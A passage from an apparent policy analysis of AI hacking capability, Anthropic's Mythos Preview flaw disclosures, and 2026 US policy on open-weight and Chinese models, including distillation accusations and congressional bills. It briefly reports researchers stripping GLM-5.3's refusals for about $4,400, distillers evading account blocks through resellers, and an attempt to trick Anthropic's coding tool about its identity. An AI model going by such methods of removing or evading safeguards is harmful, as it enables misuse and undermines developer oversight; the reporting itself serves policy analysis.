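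A broader measure suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's hacking index. Six to seven months before the end of August is late January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So while 143 days is a reasonable estimate of Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits, its lead in hacking as a whole may have lasted longer.

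### What defenders did with the time

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

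Anthropic did not say how many of its partners' flaws had been fixed in total. Public records of software flaws provide some indirect evidence. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations recorded 142% more high and critical flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Companies often record a flaw when they release the fix, so some of this increase probably reflects repairs.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. People still had to check each flaw, report it and write a fix.

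Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for flaws of every severity in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Date | Reported to open-source projects | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

If developers fixed flaws at a steady pace between these dates, they had fixed about 415 by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. At that pace, a little over three a day, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years.

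These figures probably undercount the fixes, because some projects repair flaws without announcing it. In May, many projects were also still within the customary 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but by November that window no longer explained most of the backlog. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

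The totals also contain errors. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates. The security company VulnCheck found discrepancies in the published data and counted 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. It also calculated that Anthropic had passed on less than 10% of its findings to the people who could fix them.

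Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched by early June, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving them the details. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since they would help attackers. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking most of the 10,000 flaws.

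A published fix protects only the people who install it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, then look for machines that still have it. Months of extra time are therefore worth most to organizations such as Mozilla, which can write a fix quickly and deliver it to most of its users.

Some of the repairs didn't depend on withholding Mythos Preview. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, though some of these companies may have acted because of Anthropic's warning.

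It is too early to know how much harm the delay prevented. Blanco reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, and that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but five or six weeks is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

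### Would five months help against a biological weapon?

Part of the approach carries over to biology. A developer could give a model with dangerous biological skills to vetted defenders before anyone else had a comparable one. Companies that screen DNA orders could use it to look for harmful sequences their software misses, then update the software. This would be much like fixing a flaw in a browser, and five months might be enough.

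Most other biological defenses are slower. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but vaccines and treatments need laboratory work, trials and manufacturing, and defenders may not know which pathogen to prepare for. Even rules take a long time. The new DNA-screening policy takes full effect 11 months after its publication, and 143 days would cover less than half of that period.

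Attackers are slower in biology too. Someone who downloads a model that writes exploits can use it the same day, while a would-be bioterrorist still has to do the laboratory work. Delaying the model's release may matter less if that work remains the harder part. If a model did remove that obstacle, a delay of a few months would protect defenders much less than it protected Mozilla, and a longer delay would matter more.

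### A company's choice about a closed model

In April, Anthropic held back general access to Mythos Preview, a paid service. No government ordered it to do so, and a ban on publishing weights would not have affected such access.

If Anthropic had planned to publish Mythos Preview's weights on April 7, a ban could have made people who rely on downloads wait about 143 days for a model similarly good at building exploits. Blocking an American open model weaker than GLM-5.3 in September would not have kept any new hacking ability from anyone.

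An article on Lawfare calls the effort to keep such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to improve their cybersecurity instead. Z.ai's release supports the first claim, at least over periods longer than a few months. But this case combined the two approaches, because the partners used the withheld model to find the flaws.

A publication ban alone would not produce that benefit. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws because Anthropic gave it access to the model, not merely because attackers lacked it. If a government blocked a release without arranging access for defenders, defenders would have five more months before attackers got a comparable model but would have to find the flaws with weaker tools.

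## The 2026 policy decisions on American and Chinese open models

In August 2026 the White House decided which new AI models the government wanted to test before release, reportedly leaving out American open-weight models. Officials were also looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese open models. In November, two House committee chairmen urged officials to do this and to support American open models. None of these measures would stop an American developer from publishing weights.

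### A review that skips open models

President Trump's June order encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. On August 4, officials explained the details to executives from the leading AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) of The Wall Street Journal reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the review covers only closed American models that rank among the best at hacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not.

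An official told reporters that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The exemption for open models is less certain, because journalists learned of it from unnamed people who described the framework to them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported it. The White House did not plan to publish the text, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). When the Protect Democracy Project sued for the records, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found. Those pages included a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to a related item in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

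Ramkumar presents the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. The exemption also fits the AI Action Plan's promise of a supportive environment for open developers.

The exemption probably made little difference in August. American open models trailed the leading closed ones, so few if any would have ranked among the best at hacking. The exemption would matter if an American open model reached that level. Officials have the most reason to test such a model early, because nobody can withdraw it after release, and restricting that kind of model might also buy time.

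If a developer planned to publish an open model on April 1, a review that covered open models would let the government start testing on March 2. Under the exemption, officials would download the model on April 1 along with everyone else. CAISI took 31 days to test GLM-5.2 and publish the results. At that speed, its assessment of the new model would appear on May 2.

Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who said exempt open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Such a review would help only if officials learned of the jump before the model was published.

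The reported criteria also cover only hacking, so a closed model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review.

The review is voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar's newspaper that skipping it would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework. Open developers avoid such delays, which gives them a small advantage over closed competitors.

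### Ways to discourage Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 in July "compressed a year's worth of unresolved AI policy debate into a single news cycle", wrote Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. Officials had already considered several measures against Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Axios, describes four:

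- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List
- security warnings from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office
- an executive order making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromises them
- Commerce Department rules that would treat Chinese open models as a supply-chain risk

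These ideas stalled because some officials feared they would hurt innovation. By July 2026 several of those officials had left, and the administration was leaning toward purchasing rules, the threat of entity listings, and public warnings. One source told Axios that this approach would be "slower and more durable" than a ban.

Putting a company on the Entity List may do less than supporters hope. The list mainly controls what Americans may send to a company, though Axios's sources expected a listing to cut Americans off from the company's technology unless they had a license. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the list, and anyone can still download its model GLM-5.3.

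David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of asking the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Sources told Axios that large AI companies or their allies had proposed limits on open models every few months. This supports part of Sacks's complaint, although a company can have a selfish reason for pointing out a real danger. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, dismissed concerns about using good ones.

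In an August commentary, CNAS (2026) argued against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It recommended gathering better evidence while acting directly to weaken China's AI developers.

In November the Treasury Department and the White House science office discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped to embarrass companies into switching without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The day after the Reuters report, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and struck a warm tone toward China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

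At the end of November, the executive branch's main measures stood like this:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Voluntary review of leading closed American models | In place, with the text unpublished |
| Exemption for American open models | Reported by several news outlets |
| Government warning about distillation | Issued in September |
| Entity listing of more Chinese developers | Considered in 2025, and later used as a threat |
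| Liability for hosts and supply-chain rules | Considered, then dropped |
| Disclosure of Chinese model use | Under discussion |

The measures against Chinese models could reduce American companies' dependence on those models, but they would do little to delay an attacker, who can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro even if Airbnb discloses which models it uses.

### The September warning about distillation

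On September 8, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

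Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are especially useful for distillation because the new model can learn the method as well as the result. American companies forbid this use and do not sell to customers in China. The agencies say Chinese developers get around these restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. The developers also buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams, and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks one.

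The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altering answers could make the data those copiers collect less useful, but a company may also give worse answers, without explanation, to ordinary customers it wrongly suspects.

The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, which is a much stronger claim than saying the companies use it.

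### The House chairmen's investigation

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, began their investigation in April 2026. They already suspected distillation, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They also wanted to know whether American businesses had a real alternative to expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

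The committees wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and then to the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three provided documents and briefed staff. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted federal agencies, academics, cybersecurity executives and leading American AI developers. Some of those developers compete with the Chinese models under investigation.

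The chairmen published their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on November 20. They presented the three companies as illustrations and not as a representative sample. The report has five findings:

1. **American companies widely use Chinese open models, and this use is hard to track.** Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls.
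2. **Businesses choose these models for their price, flexibility and performance.** In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
3. **Much of China's apparent progress comes from American models.** American companies also reportedly earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories.
4. **Beijing supports open models in order to make other countries dependent on them.** Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.
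5. **The risks are growing.** The chairmen cite GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits, and research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

The first finding is well supported for the three companies. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures would not reveal their use of the models. The report's broader figure is that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository, but a company may download a model and never deploy it.

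The chairmen compared Chinese models with Huawei telecom equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. But it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A company can replace a model with a software update, which is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of cell towers, but it first has to find where the model is used, and that may be harder than replacing it.

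Hosting Qwen on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledged. It does not remove hidden flaws in the model or its code.

Some of the evidence for the fifth finding applies to open models from any country. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate on dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. People can do the same to an American open model, as others did to Llama 2.

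The chairmen also described a series of attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports they cited, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of harm than a laboratory test, but it does not show that the attacker needed a Chinese model or one with published weights.

### Is the six-month lead gone?

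The chairmen wrote that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to "remain safely six months behind the American frontier" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main evidence was Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview had five months earlier.

The lags of four to seven months that evaluators measured in 2026 mostly support this as a warning about hacking, but Epoch AI's broad hacking index put GLM-5.3 itself six to seven months behind. These comparisons include only models that companies had released or, for Mythos Preview, given to selected partners, so a secret American model could make the true lag longer.

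Officials therefore should not plan on having six months, but the evidence does not show that the lag in hacking is always shorter than that. CAISI has published no lag figure for biological weapons, another critical area.

Whether six months was ever a safe margin also depends on how quickly defenders can repair their software, which varies widely.

Washington also probably never agreed on the size of the lead. In its 2025 investigation of DeepSeek, the China committee put the American lead at about three months, not the often-cited 18 months, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In testimony to the same committee in April 2026, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. If the three-month figure was right in 2025, the chairmen's five-month comparison does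 not show that China has been steadily catching up.

### Does Chinese progress depend on American models?

American companies could slow Chinese developers by guarding their closed models better, but this would make little difference if those developers learn mostly from their own research rather than from the outputs of American models.

There is plenty of evidence of distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) says that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the outputs of American models. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have each reported distillation campaigns. These companies would benefit from tougher action against Chinese competitors,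 but they can also see the suspicious traffic on their own servers. The intelligence agencies add details that would be odd to invent, such as their claim that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

It is harder to establish how much distillation contributes. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Five billion tokens of answers from American models would be about 0.03% of that. A small amount of carefully chosen data can still matter a lot near the end of training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or write software. But the developer first needs a strong base model, and stolen answers on that scale would not provide one.

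Some of the agencies' evidence is also careless. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it for later models, but not for R1, the release that alarmed Washington. The agencies' list of 18 sources for Moonshot includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and names one of Google's image generators twice, once by its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies may have listed every model that each company queried, whether or not the answers were useful.

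There is also evidence of original Chinese research. *Two Loops* (2026), from Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, credits Chinese laboratories with advances in training and model design that are now standard in the industry. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5, yet K3 beat Fable 5 on a frontend coding leaderboard. A model trained only to imitate Fable 5 would not be expected to overtake it, although Moonshot could have combined lessons from several American models.

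Distillation seems to speed up Chinese developers, who could probably also make progress without it. The agencies write that it makes development significantly faster, but their summary does not include an estimate of how many months it saves.

Events in late 2026 may provide a better test. American companies strengthened their defenses, and in November Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. But the government tightened access to chips in the same period, so if the lag grows to nine months, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

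### What dependence would change

If distillation cuts the time a rival needs to match an American model from 14 months to 10, blocking suspicious accounts could restore those four months without restricting any open release.

Z.ai matched Mythos Preview's exploit-building skills even though Anthropic had kept that model private, but Z.ai may still have had help from another American model. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which had completed the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview, and the agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. If those data helped Z.ai improve its model's hacking skills, OpenAI's decision to sell GPT-5.5 may have shortened the delay that Anthropic gained by withholding Mythos Preview.

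Publishing a model's weights makes distillation impossible to police, because a Chinese developer can run the model on its own machines and generate as many answers as it likes without an account that could be closed. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It was probably a minor source, since Moonshot also had answers from much stronger closed models. Banning the release of gpt-oss-20b would have left the other models on the list available.

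Publishing the weights of a leading model such as Claude Fable 5.2, however, would give every Chinese developer unlimited access to a better model whose outputs they could use for training. Chinese developers' dependence on the outputs of American models therefore strengthens the case against publishing the best models, but adds little to the case for restricting weaker ones.

Better protection of closed models could eventually change this. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and Amazon's Ergo had 323. If Chinese developers stalled and American open developers gained five points a month, the best American open model would move ahead after three months. From then on, restricting American releases could buy time again, as it might have in 2024. This would require American open developers to keep improving, either through their own research or with permission to learn from closed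 models.

### Limiting Chinese models, building American ones

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want an American open-weight initiative, regular evaluations of Chinese models, a standard for tracing a model's origins, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. Other sections of the report cover sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation and working with allies.

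The chairmen also asked Trump to give American open-weight developers federal computing power and have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post. This would go further than the AI Action Plan, which did not encourage agencies to use open models.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to keep choosing the cheaper option and ignoring security. If he is right, warnings alone will not be enough, and American models will have to compete on price.

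This program limits where Americans may use Chinese weights and aims to increase the number of American models that anyone can download, which is almost the reverse of restricting American releases. Replacing Qwen with an American model could protect a power company from a hidden flaw or a change in Alibaba's license, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading Qwen.

An American initiative could even make a dangerous ability available sooner. If Chinese developers would otherwise be first to publish a model with that ability, in August, and federal support lets an American company publish one in March, attackers would get it five months earlier. The government could avoid this by supporting models that are cheap and reliable but no more dangerous than those already available. Companies could still use them for work such as summarizing customer complaints, which does not require advanced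 skill at writing exploits.

The distillation finding creates another tension, because an American open model good enough to win back customers from Qwen might also be good enough to use in training Qwen's successor. The chairmen could reasonably accept this drawback if they think the commercial benefits are larger.

Chinese developers' military connections give limited reason to restrict American releases, because Chinese military buyers already have capable domestic models and an American open model would help them only where it was better. The committees found a July tender that required DeepSeek's technology in a cyber training facility for the People's Liberation Army. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

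### Three proposals in Congress

A stronger system could replace the voluntary review. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4.

| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
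| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be well timed for an open model, because the government would decide before anyone could download it. If the requirement applied to published weights, it would replace the reported August exemption with something close to a license to publish. Developers could then raise the First Amendment objections that courts considered in the encryption cases.

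Even without a ban, liability could discourage developers from publishing open models. A cautious company might not publish at all if courts held it responsible for copies that other people had modified. Holding it responsible only for the original version would have much less effect on open models.

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models would still need to compare each American model with the best foreign open ones to judge whether blocking it would buy time. CAISI already does much of this work for hacking, but has published little on biology.

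The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Chinese developers continued to trail American ones by three to eight months, as they have recently, they would release models as good as the best American models of December 2026 well before those measures took effect.
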